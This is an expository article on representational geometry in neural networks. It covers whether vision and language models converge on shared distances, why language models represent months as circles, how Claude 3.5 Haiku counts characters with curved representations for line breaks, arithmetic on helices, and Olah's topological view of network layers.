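If distances carry meaning, different networks that learn about the same world might arrive at similar distances. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision and language models improve, the distances they assign between the same items become more alike, and that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

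Their theoretical argument concerns models trained to recognise which observations occur together. Under idealised conditions, the dot product of two vectors approaches

f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together in time. If photographs and sentences each recorded every event in exactly one way, these probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the dot products up to a constant. The constant cancels in ‖f(a) − f(b)‖², so the distances would be identical. Real photographs and sentences do not contain the same information. Huh and colleagues point out that an image can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

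Huh and colleagues compared neighbours rather than distances. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture-caption pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and calculated the share that the two lists had in common. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or between one and two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

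They also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, near and far. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes them as saying that CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind.

### Shared neighbours without shared distances

Two statistical problems can make large models look more alike than they are. CKA gives positive scores even to unrelated vectors when they have many dimensions and the sample is small, so wider models score higher. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score because they have more pairs of layers.

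Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both. They shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers, and found the threshold τ that only 5% of such searches exceeded. A real score s then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 items. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the quality of the language model. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement at all after the correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on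 how far apart they are, and they name this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

Their comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with a global score that ignores distances. The score counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total length. In the rectangle, it consists of cat–kitten, dog–puppy and one of the two longer sides. After the same correction, the tree score also rose with model size, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour score.

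They then added distances. Each shared link counted in full only if the two models gave it the same length, after adjusting for overall scale. Otherwise it counted as

exp( −|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ )

where D₁ and D₂ are the two lengths and τ now sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts as 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. The table gives the percentage of each original score that remained.

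| Tolerance τ | Shared neighbours | Shared tree links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall as the tolerance became stricter. Judging by these numbers, the length of a shared link typically appears to differ by only 10 to 20%, although distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway. The scores also rose less with model size at stricter tolerances, which is more informative than the fall itself. Larger models match each other more often on which items belong together, but their match on exact distances improves much less. You and colleagues found the same pattern with an approximate curved metric in place of straight-line distance, so ignoring curvature does not seem to explain it.

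It is doubtful that the spanning tree shows any global structure. If no two distances are equal, the tree includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. With 1,024 points, these links make up at least 512 of the tree's 1,023. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the overlap between trees mostly repeats the overlap between nearest neighbours. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but they showed no established trend with model size. The evidence for convergence therefore remains mostly local.

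*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extended the comparison from 1,024 pictures to as many as a million and found that the local trend, the link between language performance and shared neighbours, weakened as the collection grew. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a bridge might be other structures that are only roughly similar. In a collection of a million, they would probably be very similar bridges, and a caption may not contain the details that determine which is closest.

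Networks trained on the same kind of data seem to have similar angles between their activation vectors, as well as similar neighbours. Maiorca describes a method that replaces each activation vector with its cosine similarities to those of a fixed set of example inputs. If two networks give roughly the same similarities, the first half of one can feed into the second half of the other without further training. Huh and colleagues cite a case where this worked with an encoder trained on one language and a decoder trained on another. The angles in two networks can therefore be similar enough to make parts of the networks interchangeable in practice, even if stricter tests would find that their distances differ.

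## Loops and curves in language models

In 2024 Engels and colleagues found that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles, with Sunday next to Monday and December next to January. They edited the circular part of the activation vectors in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" The answers changed accordingly, and Engels and colleagues concluded that the models use the circles to do calendar arithmetic.

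Such interventions show that a model gets the day from that part of the vector, but not how it calculates the answer. To find the day two days after Monday, one network might rotate Monday's point by two sevenths of a turn, while another might convert Monday to 1, add 2, and convert the resulting 3 to Wednesday. Moving the point from Monday to Friday would change the answer to Sunday in both networks.

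Language models also represent some quantities in shapes other than circles. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared several candidate shapes for dates, times of day, durations and similar quantities. For each shape, they specified the distances it implies, fitted a linear projection of the activation vectors to reproduce those distances, and measured the error on held-out examples. The best fit was a circle, a line or a set of clusters, depending on the quantity and on the question the model had to answer. Adding noise to these subspaces impaired the models' reasoning, while adding the same amount of noise to random subspaces had little effect. This again shows that the models use the information in these subspaces, but it doesn't show that the shape itself matters.

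### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to word counts. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur close together in text, and let P_i and P_j be their separate frequencies. The table

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

records how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Word embeddings such as word2vec approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by the table only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. A word's coordinate on each axis is its entry in one eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

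Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same value as June and July. The eigenvectors are then waves around the year. Four seasons are enough to show this. Let the similarity be 4 between a season and itself, 2 between neighbouring seasons and 1 between opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
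| Winter | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Multiplying this table by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 4 − 1 = 3 for winter, 2 − 2 = 0 for spring, 1 − 4 = −3 for summer and 2 − 2 = 0 for autumn. The result is three times the original list, so the eigenvalue is 3. The full set is:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Wave |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 9 | constant |
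| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 3 | one cycle a year |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 3 | one cycle a year, a season later |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | two cycles a year |

The constant wave does not separate the seasons because it gives them all the same coordinate. The next two waves, scaled to length one and multiplied by √3, put winter at (1.22, 0), spring at (0, 1.22), summer at (−1.22, 0) and autumn at (0, −1.22). The seasons therefore lie on a circle in calendar order. Moving every season along by one leaves the table unchanged, so the two waves have equal eigenvalues and the curve is a circle rather than an ellipse. The last wave raises winter and summer by 0.5 and lowers spring and autumn by 0.5, which bends the circle into a saddle.

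Symmetry alone does not put the circle first. If opposite seasons had a similarity of 2 and neighbours only 1, the eigenvalues would be 8, 2, 2 and 4. The largest difference between the embeddings would then separate winter and summer from spring and autumn. The circle dominates only if similarity falls with distance, as it does in real text. Karkada and colleagues found that for months and years it falls roughly exponentially. If the year is a loop of length 2 and the similarity at distance d is e^(−d/σ), summed over repeated years, the wave with n cycles has an amplitude proportional to

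√( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

With σ = 1, this gives 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15 for the first three waves. The first wave produces the circle, and the others add ripples to it.

Historical years do not form a cycle, so the same argument gives an open curve with ripples, like the winding curve of years that Modell and colleagues found in GPT-2. The argument also explains why a linear probe can recover the year from such a curve, since a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line.

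Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of a language model. The proofs cover only word embeddings. A language model can also use context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the vectors for the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer. The theory doesn't explain this change.

### Removing the months' own statistics

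One test is to delete the statistics that supposedly produce the circle. Karkada and colleagues took the table for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia and removed every entry for a pair of months, as if no two months ever appeared together. When they then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out "May" because of its other meaning).

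This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words restored the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not. In a simplified model where N words depend on the time of year, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, so deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months has less effect as N grows.

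So the circle reflects the effect of the time of year on the whole vocabulary. It also arises in a method that only summarises which words occur together, so a network can have a month circle without ever using it.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the argument to other groups of transformations. If a group's transformations leave the table unchanged, the embeddings consist of that group's basic patterns, called irreducible representations. For shifts around a calendar, these patterns are the waves.

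Their main new example is the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western music. Transposition moves a chord up or down, and inversion exchanges major and minor chords. If neither affects how often chords occur together, the theory predicts two interleaved rings of equal radius, one for major chords and one for minor. Storan and colleagues counted chords in 371 Bach chorales. Averaging the co-occurrence table over all transpositions and inversions reduced it from 300 separate values to 19 but kept 82% of its variation. The rings followed the circle of fifths from music theory, and the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

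That figure mainly confirms that the table is nearly symmetric, because the prediction comes from the averaged version of the same table. For ChordBERT, a network trained on chord sequences, the cosine was 0.91, but Storan and colleagues computed the prediction from the network's own similarities. The comparison therefore tests whether the network's geometry is symmetric, not whether the music's statistics produced that geometry.

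They also reanalysed earlier work in which language models placed stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. In five of seven models, the leading patterns were spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. Word embeddings from four astronomy books gave positions with an average cosine of 0.55 to the true ones, which is about what the theory predicts for so little text.

### Counting characters in a line

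The best evidence that a language model computes with a curve comes from research on predicting line breaks. Source code, emails and scanned books often have lines of fixed width, so a model predicting such text must determine when the next word will no longer fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, the text wraps at 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. A short word like "tin" would still fit, but the next word is "aluminum", which would not, so the model should predict a line break before it.

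The model first has to count the characters since the last break. A linear probe after the first layer can recover this count, explaining 98.5% of its variance, even though the count does not lie along a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance.

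Deleting the subspace that contains this curve in one early layer greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a break. These interventions show that the model uses the count, while the evidence that it uses the curve comes from its attention heads.

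Before an attention head compares tokens through dot products, it multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and the earlier tokens' vectors by another. In this case, the tokens for earlier line breaks hold the width of the line, on a curve of its own. Suppose, for simplicity, that both curves are circles of radius 1 on which each character is a step of 2 degrees. The dot product for count i and width k is

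cos( 2° × (i − k) )

which is largest when the line is already full. If the head's matrices rotate the counts forward by 10 degrees, the dot product becomes

cos( 2° × (i + 5 − k) )

which is largest when i = k − 5. The head then responds most strongly with five characters left, whatever the width. As with the years, a straight line through the origin would not allow such a peak, because the dot product would simply be proportional to i × k.

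Gurnee and colleagues found such a twist in the weights. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the directions for count and width peaked at about 0.25, where the count equaled the width. One head's matrices raised the peak to almost 1 and shifted it to counts slightly below the width. Another randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve that separates all the values. Late in the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

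The six-dimensional curve also keeps the vectors at similar lengths and neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either some very long vectors or steps too small to distinguish reliably. A drawback of the curve is that the similarities ripple. As two counts move apart, their cosine similarity falls below zero and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this ripple by taking a circle of 150 points, each similar only to its neighbours, and compressing it into five dimensions.

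### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines a steady rise with several circles. On a circle of period T, the number n is at

( cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T) )

Adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 18 + 4 on the circle of period 10, the angles are 288 and 144 degrees. They add up to 432 degrees, or 72 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 22. The tens must come from longer periods or the steady rise. Adding angles also requires multiplication, because cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. A neuron in Llama's MLPs can do this multiplication because its output is the product of two separate functions of its input.

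In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by calculating 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by making half a turn on the month circle. They located the calculation at the prompt's last token, where the month and the number of months to add combine in layer 18. The month circle is present at the token that names the month, but at the last token a circle for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25.

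Feucht and colleagues then found small subspaces that hold the result and copied their contents from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". At layer 18, such transfers gave the predicted answer in at least 40% of cases for months, weekdays and hours, and for months this was close to the model's normal accuracy. Copying in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, made the model answer 14 or sometimes 114. This worked in more than 60% of cases and never produced a month name.

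Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but after the transfer they gave different numbers. A rotation on a 12-month circle would put both in the same place, so this result is strong evidence against such a rotation. The transfer also revealed correct sums in cases where the model answered incorrectly. For example, the model often gave the wrong month for twenty months after October, although it had computed 30.

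Deleting 28 of the layer's neurons, 0.2% of the total, reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the others reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and no group has a period of 7 or 12. Probes for these periods, trained only on addition, could also steer the model's answers about months, but only after Feucht and colleagues enlarged the circles tenfold.

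Llama uses circles to answer calendar questions, but it doesn't do the addition on the circle of months. This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, because the model still has to read "August" from some representation. The study covers only one model and questions that count forwards, and it doesn't explain how the model converts a sum of 14 into February.

### Whose helix is it?

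A helix may also represent a different quantity from the one a researcher is looking for. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit can succeed by reading 21. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (November 2026), Kumar, Prasad and colleagues tested four claims separately for two-digit addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia. Each case in the table is one combination of quantity, layer, model and method of preprocessing the vectors.

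| Claim | Test | Cases that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is readable | Average vectors differ between its values more than with shuffled labels | 1,445 of 1,620 |
| The vectors form a particular shape | A named shape, such as a helix, fits better than a smooth trend | 1,444 of 1,457 had a named shape as the best fit |
| The shape belongs to the quantity | The evidence for the shape grows after the removal of related quantities | 253 of 1,330 |
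| The answer depends on the shape | Deleting the shape's directions changes the answer's score clearly more than deleting random ones | about 42% of 1,330 |

The first row covers only the vectors without preprocessing. The best fit was usually a ribbon, here meaning a helix whose radius changes with the number. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases met the criteria for all four claims, including a stricter version of the test for shape.

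The third test is very strict. The average vectors for the last digit are mixtures of the average vectors for the product that determines it, so the last digit is almost certain to fail, even if the model computes it and relies on it. None of the answer digits or carries passed. Shapes that failed this test affected the answer as often as those that passed, so a shape labelled "inherited" can still affect the answer. The fourth test is a weak test of geometry, because Kumar and colleagues deleted or replaced the part of a vector in the space the shape occupies, but did not move the vector along the shape.

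### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues studied layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each answer, such as Wednesday, they averaged the activation vectors from all the questions with that answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's vector with each of 50 successive points from one answer to another, either along the curve or along a straight line.

On a perfect circle of radius 1 with seven evenly spaced days, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre. Its midpoint is between 0.8 and 1.2 from each of the seven days, so it is not close to any of them. The path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

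Along the curve, the model's output probability moved steadily from each day to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, tokens unrelated to the question sometimes became more likely than any single answer. The results were similar for months, letters and ages.

Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve through the model's output probabilities and compared distances along it with distances between the activation vectors. The table gives the correlations.

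| Answers | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Part of the steering result follows from the method, because the curve passes close to the average vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model can be expected to answer Tuesday and Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues provide more convincing evidence by working in reverse. They looked for activation vectors that would make the outputs follow their natural curve, and the resulting path bent in the same way as the activation curve.

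Layer 28 also comes well after layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues located the addition. The steering therefore shows how the model turns an answer it has already computed into probabilities, but shows little about the arithmetic.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steered a continuous quantity, the mean of a language model's predictions. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a long series of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and spread. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with a constant spread, the activation vectors traced a curve. Steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700 moved the predicted mean to 500 but made the predicted distribution much wider. Steering along the curve largely preserved the distribution's width.

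The widening is not inevitable. In the last layer, leaving aside the final normalisation, a point halfway between two vectors gives each number the average of its two scores. For exact normal distributions with the same spread s, that average is

−½ [ (x − 300)² + (x − 700)² ] / 2s² = −(x − 500)² / 2s² + constant

which is a normal distribution around 500 with the same spread. A likely reason for the widening is that the model's scores for very unlikely numbers do not follow the bell curve. This makes almost no difference to the original predictions but matters halfway between them.

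### Curves in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds vectors from single directions, so none of its units corresponds to a whole curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways it can still represent one. It can use a small fixed group of directions that span the space around the curve, or it can cover the curve with many directions, each active on a short stretch.

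They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found an inefficient mixture of the two. The autoencoders needed many more directions to rebuild a curve than the curve has dimensions, and several directions often covered the same part of it. For weekdays, different directions were most active near different days. For years, some directions responded to the decade, and others responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years.

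The geometry is therefore still present, but it can't be seen from any single direction. Steering with one direction may also push a vector off the curve. In artificial data with known shapes, the autoencoders came closest to the compact solution with an intermediate number of active directions.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble the curves by grouping directions. Grouping them by cosine similarity failed, because directions for distant parts of a curve need not be similar. Using statistics about which directions are often active together, and which rarely are, worked better. This recovered the curves for temperature and colour, as well as an unexpected one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method unreliable, because some directions respond to several unrelated things.

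The line-break study got a better result with ten directions, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Together they closely reproduced the curve of 150 character counts, with slight kinks near each direction. However, Gurnee and colleagues could select the directions because they knew which quantity they were looking for.

### Circles made of separate detectors

A circle can also arise when a network stores many yes-or-no features in too few dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress lists of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage into 1,000 numbers and then restore them. Each word i has a direction w_i. If f_i is 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise, the network's estimate of f_i is

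ReLU( ‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ (w_i·w_j) f_j + b_i )

where the sum runs over all the other words and b_i is a constant. With ten times as many words as dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so words interfere with each other. The interference can help. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so if their directions are similar, the presence of one is useful evidence for the other.

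The directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. The network's task did not require that order, and the network never did arithmetic. A separate linear decoder could still identify which months were present, with an R² of 0.98. The circle in this network therefore consists of twelve separate detectors whose directions overlap because of how the words co-occur.

The arrangement also depends on the number of dimensions available. A network trained on twelve artificial features with calendar-like correlations arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and all perpendicular to each other when it had twelve. The months in the text network also stopped forming a circle as the network became wider. A circle needed for a calculation should remain when dimensions are added, so its disappearance suggests that it was not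 needed for one.

Prieto and colleagues contrast such detectors with features that exist because the network needs the value they encode, such as an angle or a map coordinate. To show the difference, they trained two small networks on data with uncorrelated inputs. One did modular addition, which wraps around like a clock, and developed circles. The other determined the direction from one American city to another and developed a map. Prieto and colleagues then deleted either the directions that encode the values or everything else.

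| What remains | City directions, accuracy | Modular addition, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the directions that encode values | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

In these two networks, correlations cannot explain the shapes, and the calculation depends on the directions that form them. The map network's coordinates were also readable for cities outside the probe's training data, but this is weaker evidence because Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts readable coordinates in embeddings that come from word counts alone.

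The two explanations are harder to separate in a language model, where months are correlated and also take part in calculations. Replacing one month's vector with another's does not separate them, because twelve unrelated detectors would respond in the same way. Steering around the circle does not separate them either, because detectors whose directions form a circle will respond in order. A better test is whether the network performs a single operation that depends on the values being regularly spaced. Attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku perform such an operation when they shift character counts relative to line widths. A single matrix can shift 150 counts by about the same amount in just six dimensions only if their vectors are regularly arranged.

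## Layers that bend a space without changing its topology

A loop of months or a curve of character counts exists in particular layers, and every later layer moves its points again. In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah argues that a common kind of layer can stretch and bend any shape it receives but cannot tear, glue or fold it. If this were true of whole networks, topology would be the only geometric property that passes unchanged from input to output.

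### Three homeomorphisms in a row

Olah considers a layer that computes tanh(Wx + b), with as many outputs as inputs. W is a square matrix of weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The layer works in three steps:

- It multiplies x by W. If the determinant of W is not zero, W has an inverse, and both W and its inverse are continuous.
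- It adds b. Subtracting b undoes this.
- It applies tanh to each coordinate. Since tanh is continuous and always increasing, it has a continuous inverse, artanh, which takes numbers between −1 and 1.

Each step is a homeomorphism onto its image (the set of points it can produce). Composing homeomorphisms gives another homeomorphism, so the layer and any stack of such layers are also homeomorphisms onto their images.

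For example, let W have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let b be (0, −1). Multiplying the point (1, 0.5) by W gives (1.5, 0.5), adding b gives (1.5, −0.5), and applying tanh gives about (0.905, −0.462). To reverse the layer, we apply artanh to get back (1.5, −0.5), add 1 to the second coordinate to get (1.5, 0.5), and subtract the second coordinate from the first to get (1, 0.5).

### A disc inside a ring

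Olah's main example has two classes of points in the plane. One fills a disc of radius 1/3 around the origin, and the other fills the ring between radii 2/3 and 1. The last step of the network has to separate them with a straight line.

If every layer has two units and an invertible weight matrix, the network maps the whole plane homeomorphically onto part of the plane. A circle of points in the ring becomes a closed loop that still surrounds the image of the disc's centre. If the loop lay entirely on one side of a line, everything it surrounds would lie on that side too, so no line can separate the classes.

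If one of the matrices has no inverse, it flattens the plane onto a line or a single point. The ring surrounds the disc, so some ring points land in the same place as disc points. For example, keeping only the horizontal coordinate sends both (0, 0) from the disc and (0, 0.8) from the ring to 0. Later layers cannot separate these points, however many are added.

This rules out a perfect score but still allows a good one. Olah's two-unit network classified 80% of the points correctly. If the points were spread evenly over both shapes, five sixths of them were in the ring, so always answering "ring" would have scored higher, at 83%. But a two-unit network could in principle do much better by pulling most of the ring to one side and leaving only a thin strand around the disc. On a finite training set, the strand need not cause any errors, because it can run between the sampled points.

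Olah expects the output of such a network to change very steeply near the strand, and points out that tiny changes to an image can make good classifiers fail. These failures could have many other causes, so they are weak evidence that real classes surround one another.

### Adding a third unit

With a third unit the problem becomes easy. One solution uses three units that respond to three directions 120 degrees apart:

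h₁ = tanh(x − 1)

h₂ = tanh(−x/2 + (√3/2)y − 1)

h₃ = tanh(−x/2 − (√3/2)y − 1)

| Point | Location | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Sum (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | centre of the disc | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −2.28 |
| (1/3, 0) | edge of the disc | −0.58 | −0.82 | −0.82 | −2.23 |
| (2/3, 0) | inner edge of the ring | −0.32 | −0.87 | −0.87 | −2.06 |
| (−2/3, 0) | inner edge of the ring | −0.93 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −2.10 |

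The sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ stays below −2.22 on the disc and above −2.10 on the ring, so the plane h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = −2.15 separates them. This is possible because the layer has bent the input plane into a bowl in three dimensions, with the disc at the bottom and the ring around the side.

Olah also gives a one-dimensional example. One class is the interval from −1/3 to 1/3, and the other is the two intervals from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A single unit keeps the points in order or reverses them, so no threshold can separate the middle interval from both ends. With two units, one switching from 0 to 1 at −1/2 and the other at 1/2, the three intervals land near (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a diagonal line separates the middle one from the other two.

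### A shape's own topology and its placement

The three-unit layer separates the classes without tearing or gluing the space. Applying artanh to its outputs, adding 1 and solving the linear equations recovers x and y exactly. The layer is therefore a homeomorphism onto its image, so the disc and the ring keep their Betti numbers. The same is true of any wider layer whose weight matrix has linearly independent columns and whose activation function is continuous and strictly increasing.

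The arrangement of the shapes in the surrounding space changes. A ring with a disc inside it and a ring with a disc beside it have the same intrinsic topology, with two pieces and one loop. In the plane, the disc cannot move continuously from inside the ring to outside without hitting it, but in three dimensions it can be lifted out.

Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, call properties of the placement extrinsic and properties such as Betti numbers intrinsic. For the disc and the ring, the relevant extrinsic property is the winding number, which counts how many times a circle in the ring goes round the disc's centre. It is 1 or −1 when the disc lies inside the ring and 0 when the disc lies beside it.

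This distinction resolves much of the disagreement over whether layers change topology. A layer can preserve the topology of the data and still untangle the classes, because untangling changes how the classes are placed in the space. The Betti numbers of two classes therefore do not determine whether a flat boundary can separate them.

The way two classes are placed is unlikely to stop a wide layer from separating them. Ren and Lim cite a proof that ReLU networks with d + 1 units per layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region of d-dimensional space, so one more unit per layer than the input has dimensions is enough to give two separate classes different outputs. Olah quotes a related result, that 2n + 2 dimensions are enough to untangle any n-dimensional manifold. Mabrok's estimates of the dimension of activation vectors in language models never exceeded 30. If those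 vectors lay on 30-dimensional manifolds, 62 dimensions would be enough to untangle them, and even the smallest of the models has 768.

The obstacle also depends on the boundary being flat. A rule that gives each point the class of its nearest labelled neighbours could separate the disc from the ring without any layers. Olah tried such a rule on networks that misclassified 1% of handwritten digits, using it in place of the final layer, which draws flat boundaries. The error fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

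### What breaks the argument

Olah's theorem needs a square, invertible weight matrix and an activation function with a continuous inverse. Many networks lack at least one of these:

- *Narrowing layers*. A linear map with fewer outputs than inputs always sends some different points to the same place. The data may still escape, if they occupy only part of the space. The first coordinate of the earlier helix, for instance, is enough to identify every point on it.
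- *Singular weights*. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) sends (2, −1) and all its multiples to the origin. A randomly chosen matrix is almost never exactly singular, but it can be close enough for rounding or noise to hide differences between points.
- *ReLU*. With two units, every point with two negative coordinates goes to the origin. ReLU also sends both the ring point (0.2, −0.8) and the disc point (0.2, 0) to (0.2, 0). A wider layer can avoid the loss by computing both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), since their difference is x.

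Olah's proof does not apply to ReLU, but its conclusion about the disc and the ring still holds. Ren and Lim prove that a plain network with two units per layer cannot separate the disc from the ring if its activation function is continuous and monotonic, meaning that it never switches between rising and falling.

For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, the proof uses a steady slide of each coordinate from its value before the activation to its value after it. If one point starts with a lower coordinate than another, that coordinate stays lower until the end of the slide, when the two may become equal. A disc point and a ring point can therefore meet only at the end, and if they do, the network can no longer separate them. Otherwise, the winding number stays the same throughout, because it is a whole number and cannot change gradually. It is still 1 or −1 after the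 activation, while two classes on opposite sides of a line would have a winding number of 0.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, remove the restriction. They allow a ReLU network to compute the absolute value:

|x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x)

For x = −3, this gives −3 + 6 = 3. Applying it to both coordinates folds the plane into one quarter. In the folded plane, the two coordinates of a disc point add up to less than 0.48, while those of a ring point add up to more than 0.66, so two units are enough to make the classes separable by a straight line. Unlike the bowl, this solution changes the ring's topology by folding it into a quarter of a ring, which has no hole.

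Ren and Lim show that a two-unit residual network, which has skip connections, can separate the disc from the ring by folding the space. Some activation functions, such as GELU, can fold a space without skip connections because they decrease slightly before they increase. Transformers have skip connections, and many also use such activation functions, so their layers may not preserve topology.

### The same meanings under a different geometry

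The LessWrong post *Semantic Topological Spaces* (TristanTrim, January 2026) applies these ideas to meaning. Its example is a network that labels pictures of cats and dogs. Some pictures show ambiguous animals, so one can move gradually from clear cats to clear dogs. TristanTrim proposes that the same distribution of meanings could recur in each layer. A path from cat to dog in the space of images would then also be a path in the space of labels, although the distances along it would differ.

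An earlier post, *Zoom Out*, describes a concept as a boundary around certain locations in such a space. In its comments, TristanTrim names Olah's article as one basis for the approach and argues that position, not direction, is fundamental to meaning.

TristanTrim wants to study continuity of meaning before distance because distance depends heavily on the layer. In pixel space, a slight change in lighting moves an image a short way, while shifting the whole picture sideways moves it a long way. In label space, distance reflects how strongly the network classifies an image as a cat. Both distances have uses, and TristanTrim doubts that one measure of semantic distance would suit every purpose.

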